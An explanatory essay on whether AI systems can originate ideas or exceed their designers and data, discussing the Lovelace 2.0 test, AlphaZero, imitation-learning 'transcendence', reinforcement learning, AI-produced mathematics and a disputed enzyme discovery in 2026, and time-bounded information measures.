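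Whether the criticism succeeds depends on what counts as an explanation. If listing every step is enough, no ordinary program can pass, because its designer can always record the steps. But for a large system, such a list would explain very little. A network with a billion adjustable numbers does roughly two billion multiplications and additions for each piece of text it produces. At ten seconds each, a person would need more than 600 years to check them, and might still have no idea why the network chose it. If an explanation has to show why, then people may be able to build something without being able to explain it, as brewers did for thousands of years before anyone knew what yeast did.

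In Riedl's own test, Lovelace 2.0, a human judge chooses a type of work, such as a story or a painting, and constraints it must satisfy. The agent passes if the judge is satisfied that the result is of the right type and meets all the constraints; no explanation is required. A referee who knows the type of work can veto demands that would be unrealistic for an average person. The result does not have to be beautiful, or better than an unskilled person could manage.

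In Riedl's example, a judge asks for a love story with an alien abduction and a talking cat, in which the girl saves the world. To compare agents, each judge gives a series of tests, with one constraint in the first, two in the second and so on, and stops at the first failure.

| Test | Constraint added | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A boy falls in love with a girl | Pass |
| 2 | Aliens abduct the boy | Pass |
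| 3 | The girl saves the world | Pass |
| 4 | A talking cat helps her | Fail, because the cat never speaks |

The agent has passed three tests and failed the fourth. Riedl describes the final score as the average number of tests passed, but his formula averages the number of the first test failed, which is always one higher. If the agent first fails at tests 3 and 6 with two more judges, the formula gives (4 + 3 + 6)/3, or about 4.3, when the agent has passed an average of about 3.3.

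Riedl intended the free choice of constraints to make the test hard to pass by retrieving a stored story, and it does. He also claimed that it makes the test resistant to Searle's Chinese room argument. This is doubtful, because Searle allowed the program in his room to answer as well as any native speaker. Riedl wrote that no story generator could pass in 2014, mostly because such programs needed someone to describe the world of the story beforehand. That obstacle has largely gone. *On the Creativity of Large Language Models* (Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2023) describes models that write poems, songs and novels on demand.

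Passing Lovelace 2.0 is evidence of ability, and it counts against the idea that a machine needs orders for every operation, since the judge may not know how to write the story. It is weaker evidence that the machine originated anything, because the judge thought of the aliens and the cat, and the test doesn't establish who deserves credit for the rest.

Later researchers have used the name even more loosely. In *The Lovelace Test of Intelligence*, Gajewska (2025) asked 46 people with a background in cognitive or computer science to tell AI-generated images from human art, and under some conditions they did no better than chance. This tests whether people can distinguish the images, not where the ideas in them came from. OpenAI, which made the image generator, had also already chosen most of the AI images for display.

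### Networks that nobody can explain

Large neural networks, learned systems made of many simple connected units, seem good candidates for the 2001 test. Wyse (2019), in *Mechanisms of Artistic Creativity in Deep Learning Neural Networks*, calls them "notorious for their opacity". If a network writes a good story and can do so again, and its designers can explain only the arithmetic, it appears to meet all three conditions.

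In an interview in Mind Matters' *Thinking Machines?* (2020), Bringsjord partly concedes this, accepting that such systems are black boxes and so satisfy one of his criteria. He says they still fail because people already understand the tasks. For instance, anyone can define perfect play in the board game Go, even if they cannot follow how a program approximates it. He says a novel would be different, since nobody has an algorithm for writing one. A novel "of the right type" would impress him if he could verify that it contained no stored passages.

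This reply changes the test, because the third condition was about how the agent produced its output and Bringsjord now asks whether people could in principle specify the task. Perfect play in Go is easy to define only if we ignore the time needed to compute it, as Newman had pointed out about chess. The reply also doesn't exclude language models, because nobody has a definition of a good novel for them to approximate. If one wrote a novel that Bringsjord admired, he would have to accept it or find another condition.

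A deeper problem is that the test's result depends on what the designer knows. If a network passes today and researchers work out next year exactly how it wrote its story, it will no longer pass, even though neither the network nor the story has changed. Good's suggestion about machine "judgement" had the same fault. Still, a designer who cannot explain a plot twist even afterwards probably did not think of it and put it in. That weakens the designer's claim to the credit, but it does not show that the network deserves it.

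*Self-recognition in conversational agents* (2020) also requires the system to distinguish itself from its creator and claim the work as its own. But claiming a work is neither sufficient nor necessary for being its author, since a programmer can make any program print "I wrote this" and a poet who publishes anonymously is still the author of the poem.

### People have inputs too

Supporters of the authorship reading say that a program originates nothing because everything it does comes from its design, its data and what users type. One reply is that, by this standard, people originate nothing either, because their genes, upbringing, teaching and chance encounters shape every idea they have.

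The poet Samuel Taylor Coleridge is a good test case, because he left notebooks from the time when he was writing *The Ancient Mariner*. The scholar John Livingston Lowes followed up every source they mention, and every footnote in those sources. Boden finds compelling his case that many of the poem's images came from sailors' diaries, travel books and scientific reports, yet the poem is still considered Coleridge's own work. She adds that no system can start from a blank slate, and that people normally pick up their styles of thought from their culture.

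The argument shows that having inputs is not a good enough reason to deny that a program originates anything, so the objector has to find some other difference. It does not show that any program does originate something.

One possible reason to deny programs credit is that their designers have intentions, as Samuel stressed when he traced a machine's purposes to its programmer, but other people's intentions do not always remove credit. Boden describes a parent who leaves a gadget on the kitchen table so that a daughter struggling with her physics homework will discover the principle for herself. The parent foresees the idea and arranges for it, but the daughter is still the one who has it. She would deserve less credit if the parent had dropped heavy hints, and the same is true of the girl with the *Macbeth* image. So credit depends on how much of the particular idea someone else supplied,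 and by that measure the team that wrote every reply in Block's table has a much stronger claim to credit than the designers of a network that learned to write.

### Choosing goals

A better answer is that people choose their goals, while a program is given its goals. The prime program, for example, did not choose to look for the 10,000th prime. Franceschelli and Musolesi wrote that language models lack the intention to write and can deal only with "presented" problems.

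Credit for a work does not require having chosen its goal. A portrait painter may have no say in who sits, but the painting is still the painter's work. People also do not choose all their goals. Someone who decides to become a composer does so because of other things they care about, not all of which they chose. If origination required a person to have chosen every goal behind the work, nobody could meet the requirement.

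Some programs also choose what to work on. Douglas Lenat's AM (Automatic Mathematician) started with 100 concepts from set theory and 300 rules of thumb for combining and judging them, and it pursued the ideas its rules rated as interesting. It arrived at prime numbers, at Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes), and at a result about numbers with many divisors that Lenat had never heard of. Boden also reports the criticisms that some of the rules may have been included to make particular discoveries possible, that the user often guided the search, and that AM could not change its standard of what was interesting.

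The last criticism is the most important. People differ from AM in that they sometimes revise the standards they learn from others, as Arnold Schoenberg did when he gave up the rule that a piece of music must have a home key. This difference is real, but it is one of degree. AM's successor, EURISKO, could change its own rules of thumb, and one of its ideas earned a patent. An objector can say that EURISKO changed its rules by following other rules that Lenat had written. But Schoenberg's ability to question a rule also came from his genes and training, so this objection repeats the argument about inputs.

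### Answering for the result

People also answer for what they do. An author can defend a book, correct it, apologise for it or go to court over it. A program can do none of this in the full sense, since it might print reasons or an apology but does not lose money or its reputation. Boden discussed a related argument, that calling computers truly intelligent would commit people to respecting their goals and judgements. She thought that whether to call them intelligent was a moral and political choice as well as a factual matter.

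This is the best support for the authorship reading, because credit and blame are partly ways of treating people. If a program produces a libelous story, it makes sense to hold its makers or users responsible. But responsibility and origination are often separate. A newspaper editor may have to answer for an article that a reporter wrote, and a four-year-old can invent a joke while being responsible for very little. So designers' responsibility for an output does not show that they had the ideas in it.

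The authorship reading is most convincing when the designer supplied the particular idea or recognised its value, and least convincing when the designer supplied only a way of learning. In the second case, the designer does not earn the credit just because the program is denied it. If a language model writes the story about the talking cat, the judge supplied the idea of the cat, thousands of writers supplied the text the model learned from, and possibly nobody had thought of the ending. Some of the credit may belong to no one, which would also complicate disputes over recent discoveries made with AI.

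## Systems that outperformed their designers and their data, 2016 to 2026

Performance is often easier to measure than credit. On the performance reading, no system can outdo its makers or teachers. Samuel's checkers program had already disproved this by outplaying him, though it did not outplay the masters. Since 2016, programs have also surpassed the best human players at harder games, including one program that did so without training on human games.

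### AlphaGo and AlphaZero

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, four games to one. Its move 37 in the second game was one that expert players would hardly have considered. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) calls the move "exceptionally strong" and notes that it surprised both Lee and the commentators. DeepMind's team said afterwards that AlphaGo had estimated the chance of a human playing the move at about one in 10,000.

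AlphaGo could make that estimate because it had first learned to predict the moves in millions of positions from human games. It then improved by playing against copies of itself. The training on human games counted against move 37, but AlphaGo found the move through search and what it had learned from playing itself.

In 2017, DeepMind trained AlphaZero without using human games. The designers supplied the rules of chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, a way of encoding the board, a neural network with random starting numbers, a search method, and the result of each finished game. They gave it no openings or piece values.

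For any position, AlphaZero's network produces a probability for each legal move and an estimate of how the game will end. The search uses these figures to decide which continuations to explore, and it returns repeatedly to the ones that keep looking good. The share of the search spent on each move is usually a better guide to the best move than the network's original probabilities, so AlphaZero uses those shares to choose its moves until the game ends. Training then adjusts the network so that its probabilities move closer to the shares from the search, and its estimate closer to the actual result. Samuel had also used a search to correct a quicker judgement, but he had supplied the features, whereas AlphaZero's network had to develop its own.

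AlphaZero played about 44 million games of chess against itself. It beat Stockfish, then one of the strongest chess programs, in a 1,000-game match that DeepMind reported in 2018, winning 155 games, losing 6 and drawing the rest. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second and Stockfish about 60 million, so speed does not explain the result.

*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could accurately recover many human chess concepts from the numbers inside the trained network, although its training did not reward playing or thinking like a person. This is a problem for Dreyfus's argument that a programmer has to state what is relevant before a machine can use it, because the network learned what was relevant from only the rules and the results of games.

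AlphaZero's designers contributed a lot, including a very good search method, but none of them could play chess or Go at anything like its level. The performance reading therefore fails for these games, whether one compares AlphaZero with its designers or with the best players alive. The result is harder to extend to other tasks because few things people do are like chess, which has exact rules, lets a program easily play millions of games, and leaves no doubt about who won.

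### What four grandmasters learned

AlphaZero might have won through calculation alone, without any concepts that were new to people. Schut and colleagues reasoned that if it did have such concepts, strong players should be able to learn them.

The researchers first compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred in a position with worse lines it had considered, and looked for a pattern in the network's internal numbers that was stronger throughout the preferred line. They called such a pattern a concept. To test whether a concept was useful, they trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it, and checked whether that version improved on positions it had not seen. This test eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They then removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, which patterns from human games could account for as well as patterns from AlphaZero's own games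 could.

Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, then solved puzzles based on the surviving concepts. They studied AlphaZero's solutions before trying new puzzles on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good central square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to attack a knight, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated to the grandmaster's square. This seemingly wasteful detour weakened Black's king by drawing the pawn forward. A few moves later, that allowed White to give up the queen, normally valued at nine points, for a bishop and a knight, normally valued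 at six together. In another puzzle for the same concept, a grandmaster described a plan as "not natural".

The study was small and had no comparison group that practised without AlphaZero's solutions. An answer counted as correct if it agreed with AlphaZero. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the players may just have learned to expect strange moves, though they think this is less likely with such experienced players. Of the 13 concepts, scores rose on eight, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The study is reasonable evidence that the program had found something teachable, but its results do not reliably show how much any one concept helps.

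### Imitators that beat the people they imitate

Self-play gives a system experience that does not come from people. A system that learns only by copying people has no such experience, so it seems much more likely to be limited by its teachers' ability. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested this with chess in *Transcendence*. They use "transcendence" to mean that a model scores higher than every expert it learned to imitate.

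Researchers trained three networks to predict the next symbol in the written record of a chess game. The training games came from the website Lichess, and each network was trained only on games between players rated below a cap, which was 1000, 1300 or 1500. (A chess rating estimates a player's strength from results against other rated players.) The networks were not given the rules, a picture of the board or the players' ratings. A network that failed to produce a legal move in five attempts lost the game.

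Zhang and colleagues then measured the networks' strength in 300 games each against Stockfish at three reduced levels. The networks with caps of 1000 and 1300 both played at around 1500. By the usual formula, a player rated 1450 should score about 93% against a player rated 1000. The network with a cap of 1500 did no better than its cap.

The two successes depended on a setting called temperature. A model of this kind gives every possible continuation a probability and picks one at random according to those probabilities. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and a lower temperature favours the most likely options. Suppose three moves have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. In the usual method, a temperature of 0.5 squares these numbers and rescales them to add up to 100%, which gives about 66%, 24% and 11%. At 0.1, the first move gets over 99%. The networks reached their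 best ratings at 0.001, where they nearly always made the move with the highest probability.

At a temperature of 1, a perfect imitator plays each move, including the mistakes, as often as the experts it learned from. Zhang and colleagues prove that if all the experts contribute equally in every position, the imitator's average score is the average of theirs, so it can't exceed the best expert's. Always picking the most likely move works more like taking a vote among the experts.

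A majority vote can be right more often than any of the voters. If three experts answer a yes-or-no question, each is right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three are right is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343. The chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.441, so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. With five such experts, it is right about 84% of the time. If the experts always make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 70% of the time, however many vote. Voting can also make the result worse. If three experts are each right only 40% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 35% of the time.

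Weak chess players often play sensibly for many moves and then blunder. Different players blunder in different ways, so the most likely move in a position is often sound. The measurements fit this explanation. For the network with a cap of 1000, lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points on average, with most of the gain coming from a few positions. At the lower temperature, the network chose the move Stockfish ranked highest 29.6% of the time, up from 22.6%.

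Zhang and colleagues think that the third network failed because its data had too little variety. In positions common enough to compare, players below 1500 differed less in their choice of move than players below 1000 did. A player rated 1000 may play like a 1500 player who makes random errors, but a 1500 player apparently does not play like a 2000 player who makes random errors. The 1500 player may lack knowledge that other 1500 players also lack, in which case a vote among them cannot supply it. This explanation is plausible, but three networks are too few to confirm it.

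Even so, the experiment refutes the performance reading as a general rule about imitators. Zhang and colleagues stress that the result is modest, and deny that removing errors is evidence of "novel solutions that a human expert would be incapable of devising".

### Three ways to exceed one's sources, and a fourth

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call this removal of errors "skill denoising" and add two other ways for an imitator to surpass its sources. They tested each using simulated experts who knew and wrote about parts of a network of facts about fictional people and places.

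Denoising works only when the experts make different mistakes. A model trained on data from 100 experts, each of whom had only 20% of the facts right, answered more than 80% of questions correctly at low temperature. This was possible because about 20 experts gave the right answer to each question, while the other 80 were spread over many different wrong answers.

The second way, skill selection, works even when most people share the same misconception, provided that people who know a subject write about it more than others do. Suppose a lawyer is right about law 90% of the time and about cryptography 30% of the time, and a cryptographer is the reverse. Each scores 60% on a test split evenly between the two subjects. If each writes 80% of the text on their own subject, a model that copies the text in proportion will answer 78% of the questions in each subject correctly (0.8 × 90% + 0.2 ×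 30%), without a lowered temperature. If both write equally about both subjects, the model scores only 60%. In the experiments, models came close to perfect accuracy when there were enough experts who mostly kept to what they knew, even if each had only 1% of the facts right.

In skill generalisation, the model answers a question that none of its sources could answer. One expert might know which firm a woman works for, and another which city the firm is in, while neither knows which city she works in. Abreu and colleagues trained a model on single facts and on example questions that combined facts known to one expert, then tested it on questions that combined facts known to different experts. It got 34% right, whereas simple shortcuts would have got 20%. Varying the wording of the single facts raised this to 37%, and letting the model write out the intermediate step raised it to over 60%.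 They point out that writing out the step turns the task back into selection, since some expert knew each step.

A defender of the performance reading could concede that an imitator can exceed each of its teachers, but claim that it can't exceed what they know collectively. Denoising and selection are compatible with this claim, because at least one teacher knew each answer. Generalisation is compatible with it only if a group "knows" everything that follows from combining its members' knowledge, even what has never occurred to any of them. By that standard, mathematicians collectively knew the proof of every theorem as soon as they agreed on the axioms, and the limit no longer excludes much.

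Abreu and colleagues say their scheme leaves out skill discovery, in which a system acquires an ability that was not in the data. AlphaZero is a clear case, since it had no data from people. (Where the information in its weights came from is a separate question.) It is harder to establish whether language models do the same, because they start from so much human text.

### Whether rewards add abilities or draw them out

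Developers of language models now usually follow training on text with reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, and training makes successful attempts more likely. The check has the same role as the win signal in chess. Since 2025 researchers have disputed whether this second stage gives a model new abilities or only makes it use abilities it had already learned from text.

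Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University argued for the second view in 2025. They gave the same problems to models before and after reinforcement learning and counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. The models with reinforcement learning solved more problems when allowed one attempt at each, but the original models usually overtook them when both were allowed hundreds.

An example with two problems shows how this can happen. Suppose the original model solves the first problem in 10% of attempts and the second in 2%, while the trained model solves the first in 90% and never solves the second. A model that solves a problem with probability p on each attempt has a probability of 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ of solving it at least once in k attempts.

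| | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Average score with 1 attempt | 6% | 45% |
| Average score with 200 attempts | 99% | 50% |

The trained model is much more useful than the original, but given enough attempts, the original can do everything the trained model can and some things it can't. If this is typical, reinforcement learning works rather like lowering the sampling temperature.

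There are two good replies. Xumeng Wen and colleagues objected that with so many attempts a model can reach the right answer by bad reasoning. When they counted only attempts in which the reasoning was also correct, as judged by another language model, the trained models stayed ahead. Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a small model for much longer and on a wider range of tasks, including logic puzzles. They reported that the trained model succeeded on some tasks where the original failed however many attempts it had.

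These findings are more compatible than the two sides suggest. Brief training on familiar kinds of problems may mostly sharpen existing abilities, while longer training on unfamiliar kinds may add new ones. AlphaZero, which began with random moves, shows that learning from results can create ability with enough practice.

The dispute also depends on how many attempts should count. A language model gives almost every string of text a probability above zero, so with unlimited attempts it would eventually print any proof. By that standard, even an untrained network would have every ability. The claim that reinforcement learning only draws out abilities the model already had is therefore informative for a few hundred attempts, but becomes empty as the number grows without limit.

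### Research mathematics in 2026

An open problem in mathematics seems an ideal test, provided someone has established that it is open, because no teacher could have supplied the solution. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that the company's model GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists these problems, replied that "open" on his site meant only that he did not know of a solution, and that GPT-5 had found published ones he had missed (The Decoder, *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*). Finding them was useful, but every solution had already been available as input.

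Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, has compiled a set of 68 open Erdős problems. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of them, or about 3%, on a fixed budget. The score is low, but the two solutions are evidence against the claim that a model can only return solutions people have already found. Some of Erdős's problems have stayed open because few people worked on them, so these results do not show that the model outperforms the best mathematicians.

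OpenAI made a much larger claim on 6 October 2026, when it published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* describes them as covering 372 groups of results. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts the number of problems posed at about 4,000, so the model produced a publishable result for roughly 9%. By OpenAI's count, 63% of the 372 problems are fully solved, and another 27% are solved in special cases. The average result took computing equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

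The success rate cannot be compared with Epoch's because the problems and budgets were different and OpenAI decided which results to publish. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wants the company to also publish the problems its model failed to solve.

Many of the manuscripts come with a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Such a check is very strong evidence that the formal statement follows from the axioms, but it cannot establish that the statement matches the original problem. For example, someone could carelessly translate Goldbach's conjecture as "every even number *that is the sum of two primes* is the sum of two primes", and Lean would accept a trivial proof of it. When Leech and colleagues wrote, four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched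 the original problems.

By late November the checking had gone some way, but very unevenly.

| Claim | Announced | State of the checking |
|---|---|---|
| Solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, on the equations of fluid motion | 8 September | Has a Lean proof, which does not match the accompanying paper |
| The 372 groups of results | 6 October | About 42% have full Lean proofs; three manuscripts withdrawn and 14 revised |
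| Proof of the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension, and disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis | 26 October | Output released for experts to study |
| Proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound | 26 October | Committee accepted the Lean proof on 10 November; the written proof is unpublished |

One sign error led to the three withdrawals. It invalidated an argument in one manuscript and affected two related manuscripts. According to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, OpenAI said it found the error in an internal audit, but Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) says outside experts found it. Sutherland expects most of the results to be right or repairable, but he also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious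 ones. He worries mainly about the majority of results, which have no Lean proof. Infobae's end-of-November figure of 42% with Lean proofs matches the one Leech and colleagues gave in October, so either OpenAI had added few formal proofs or the newspaper was repeating the older count.

A team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge revealed the mismatch in the Navier–Stokes case. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code probably solves the problem, but with a different proof from the one in the paper. OpenAI said its models might have found two proofs.

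The Yang–Mills result has had the most direct check of its formal statement. Five physicists chosen by OpenAI compared the statement in the Lean code, which is about a million lines long, with the problem and were satisfied that they matched. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* quotes the committee as saying "we do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page proof in ordinary language. The result covers only the first part of the official problem.

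It also builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, a physicist who helped write the official statement of the problem, believes that ten people like Balaban would have finished the work by the 1990s. If he is right, the model did something that no person had done, but that more people working on the problem could have done. This still refutes the performance reading for a learned system, unless the comparison is with a hypothetical team of experts who have decades to work.

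Even within mathematics, a system can be better than mathematicians at finding proofs but worse than most of them at explaining one. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a colleague who looked up the model's solution to one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away.

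It is harder to determine what people contributed than whether the proofs are correct. Leech and colleagues found prompts for only ten of the results. A prompt that only states the problem leaves nearly all the work to the model, while one that suggests a method may contain the decisive idea. Some mathematicians also doubt that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of certain questions, and suspect that the model came up with them. If it did, that would weaken the objection that language models can work only on problems people give them. OpenAI did not answer when *Scientific American* asked about this.

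Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had been working on the Navier–Stokes problem, allege that OpenAI accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denies it. A correct proof cannot settle the dispute, because its correctness does not depend on who had the ideas.

### The enzyme dispute

A similar disagreement in biology is easier to follow because both sides have described what they did. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced that its Claude model had discovered a new system of enzymes in jumbo phages, large viruses that infect bacteria. The enzymes are reverse transcriptases, which read RNA and build the matching DNA.

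Anthropic's scientists asked the model to look for interesting new reverse transcriptases, giving it five examples and access to databases with billions of gene sequences. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, 950 agents (copies of the model that can plan and carry out tasks) searched for 21 hours, picked out 3,500 candidates and narrowed them down to 20. One agent then found a repeating pattern of DNA next to the gene for an unusual reverse transcriptase, though nobody yet knows what this system does. Anthropic said that such an analysis can take an experienced scientist weeks or months.

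A few days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that his group had been studying the same system for four years and had noticed the repeats more than a year earlier. The group had not published its work, but according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), Mestre had given Claude drafts of his dissertation and of a paper on the enzymes while using it for writing, coding and other tasks. He suspects that Anthropic used this material to train later models. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, and that its biologists had no access to them.

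Mestre's main evidence is the resemblance between Claude's work and his group's. Claude's agents had checked their idea against data from the same 2022 experiment that his group had analysed, and he finds it hard to believe that they could have identified such rare enzymes so quickly without help. But two independent searches for the same thing would also produce similar results, and anyone asking whether infected bacteria make these RNA molecules would have had a reason to look at that experiment. Mestre acknowledges that "coincidences happen". NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* reports no established evidence that Anthropic used his work.

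Anthropic's denial, if true, rules out only one route. In 2023, a company that Mestre had advised filed a patent application covering reverse transcriptases, including the ones he had found, and such applications normally become public after about eighteen months. Anthropic accepts that earlier research had identified the enzyme, and claims only the repeating pattern as new. Its scientists have not published their exact prompts, so outsiders cannot tell how far the prompts pointed towards the result.

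If Mestre's account is right, his group had the finding first, so it was not H-creative in Boden's terms. It could still be P-creative if nothing from his group reached the model. The DNA sequences alone cannot show whether the model discovered it independently or retrieved it from someone else's work.

DeepMind could list what it had supplied to AlphaZero in a few lines, but Claude's training data includes an enormous body of text that only Anthropic can inspect. One test would be to repeat the search with a model whose training data ended before Mestre first used Claude. If that model also found the repeats, his conversations would not be needed to explain the discovery. A failure would prove little, because an older model would probably be weaker.

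## Whether computation can create information, 2020 to 2026

Even if Claude found the DNA repeats without help, it found them in databases that people had compiled and given to it. A defender of the input-bound claim can therefore accept the discovery and still argue that the model added no information, because the repeats were already in the sequences. This is the information reading of the claim, and two theorems seem to prove it.

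### Two theorems about processing

The first theorem comes from information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948 and which measures information as a reduction in uncertainty. The Shannon entropy of a source is roughly the average number of bits needed to record each output. It is one bit for a fair coin toss and zero for a coin that always lands heads. The mutual information I(X;W) is the average number of bits by which knowing X reduces the uncertainty about W.

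Suppose W is a fair coin toss and X is the report of a witness who is right 90% of the time. The report carries about 0.53 bits about the toss. Somebody who never saw the coin then edits the report, or feeds it to a computer, and gets a result Y. By the data-processing inequality,

I(Y;W) ≤ I(X;W),

so Y carries at most 0.53 bits about the toss, whatever the computer did.

Adding randomness does not help. *Destruction is a General Strategy to Learn Generation* (Noël, 2026) describes a channel that passes on a message and also flips a coin. The receiver learns how the coin landed, which the sender did not know, but learns nothing extra about the message. Similarly, a program that throws dice produces new random bits, but they carry information only about the dice.

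The second theorem is the limit on Kolmogorov complexity (the length of the shortest program that prints a string) that also applied to the weights Samuel's program learned. If a program f turns a string x into f(x), then

K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c.

Here c is a small constant, so a program's output can exceed its input in complexity by little more than the program's length, even if the program runs for years.

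These results give the strongest modern form of the claim that programs are bounded by their inputs. Unlike Lovelace's remark, this version has a proof, which covers every program. Let X be everything that reaches a system from outside, including its program, its training data and what users type, and let W be anything in the world. The system's output cannot carry more information about W than X does. This holds even if the system learns, because training is also a form of processing. Synthetic data, which one model writes for another to learn from, only adds another processing step.

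This is hard to reconcile with AlphaZero, which started with little more than the rules of chess and ended up with megabytes of network weights. By the second theorem, those weights are barely more complex than the short program that produced them. Yet someone with only that program would know none of the strategy the network learned.

### An observer with limited time

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that the difficulty arises because both measures of information assume an observer with unlimited computing power. Such an observer would gain nothing from AlphaZero's trained network, because it could run the training program instantly. Anyone else who had only the program would need to run it for thousands of hours on specialised chips to get the network.

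A pseudorandom generator illustrates the difference. This program stretches a short random string, called the seed, into a long string that looks random. Suppose it stretches a 128-bit seed into a million bits. The output has a Shannon entropy of only 128 bits, because each of the 2¹²⁸ seeds produces just one output. An observer with unlimited computing power could look at the first 200 bits, try every seed, keep the one that fits, and predict the other 999,800 bits exactly.

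But 2¹²⁸ is about 3.4 × 10³⁸, so a computer that tried a trillion seeds a second would need about 10¹⁹ years. If the generator is a good one, no fast method predicts the next bit noticeably better than guessing does. To any observer with a realistic amount of time, the output contains nearly a million bits of uncertainty, and a deterministic program has produced almost all of them. (The proof by Finzi and colleagues concerns what happens as seeds get longer, so the figures for one 128-bit seed are only an illustration.)

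They define two measures for observers of this kind. Both depend on a time limit T and on the programs that can, within T, assign a probability to any data the source might produce. With such a program, a description of the data has two parts, the program itself and the bits that record which data occurred. An outcome with probability p takes log₂(1/p) bits to record, so an outcome with probability 1/8 takes 3 bits. P* is the program that makes the combined length of the two parts shortest on average. The epiplexity of the source, S_T, is the length of P* and measures the structure that this observer can extract. The time-bounded entropy, H_T, is the average number of bits it takes to record the data using the probabilities from P*, and it measures what still looks random to the observer.

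The following figures are invented, for a source that produces a million bits at a time.

| Program | Length of program | Bits to record the data | Total | Within the time limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: treats each bit as a coin toss | 100 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,100 | Yes |
| B: contains the main patterns | 5,000 | 600,000 | 605,000 | Yes |
| C: contains many rare patterns too | 300,000 | 400,000 | 700,000 | Yes |
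| D: tries every seed of the process that made the data | 2,000 | 128 | 2,128 | No |

Program C contains more patterns than B, but the extra patterns take more bits to write down than they save. D gives by far the shortest description but is too slow. For this observer, the data therefore has an epiplexity of 5,000 bits and a time-bounded entropy of 600,000 bits. For an observer with enough time to run D, the same data has an epiplexity of 2,000 bits and a time-bounded entropy of 128 bits.

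Yilun Xu and colleagues proposed a similar idea in 2020. Their predictive V-information counts only the information that a chosen family of models can use for prediction, and processing the data can increase it. For example, decrypting a message can make it useful to a model that could not use the encrypted version. Finzi and colleagues object that this measure limits the time a model takes to make a prediction but not the time it takes to find the model. It also does not measure structure separately from randomness.

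### Three rules of the same length

Finzi and colleagues used elementary cellular automata to see what kinds of information a computation can produce. An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells that each hold 0 or 1 and all update together in steps. A cell's next value depends only on its own value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can have eight combinations of values, and a rule assigns 0 or 1 to each combination, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules.

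The researchers filled rows of 64 cells at random and applied one rule 48 times. They then trained language models to predict the final row from the first, using 100 million tokens of such examples. (Tokens are the small pieces in which a language model reads its data.)

| Rule | A cell's next value | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity | Progress in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | The opposite of its left neighbour's value | Low | Low | Soon predicted as well as possible |
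| 30 | Its left neighbour's value, reversed if the cell or its right neighbour is 1 | As high as possible | Almost none | None |
| 54 | Its own value, reversed if either neighbour is 1 | Medium | High | Slow but continuing |

Rule 15 is easy because 48 steps only shift the starting row 48 places to the right, if the ends of the row join up. Rule 54 produces recognisable patterns that move along the row and collide, so models can learn a lot from it, though not enough to predict everything. The models learned nothing useful from rule 30.

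The older measures are the same for all these cases. Each rule takes eight bits to specify, and the first row determines the last, so the Shannon uncertainty about the answer is zero. Each run also takes the same amount of computation, 64 × 48 = 3,072 cell updates. The cases differ in how much a limited observer can learn from the results.

That number is also a reason not to read too much into the result for rule 30. Anyone who applies the rule can predict the last row exactly after 3,072 easy steps. The models failed because they had to go from the first row to the last without working through the rows in between. When Finzi and colleagues used only eight steps of rule 30, a model learned to predict the result perfectly, although it was much worse at working backwards to the starting row.

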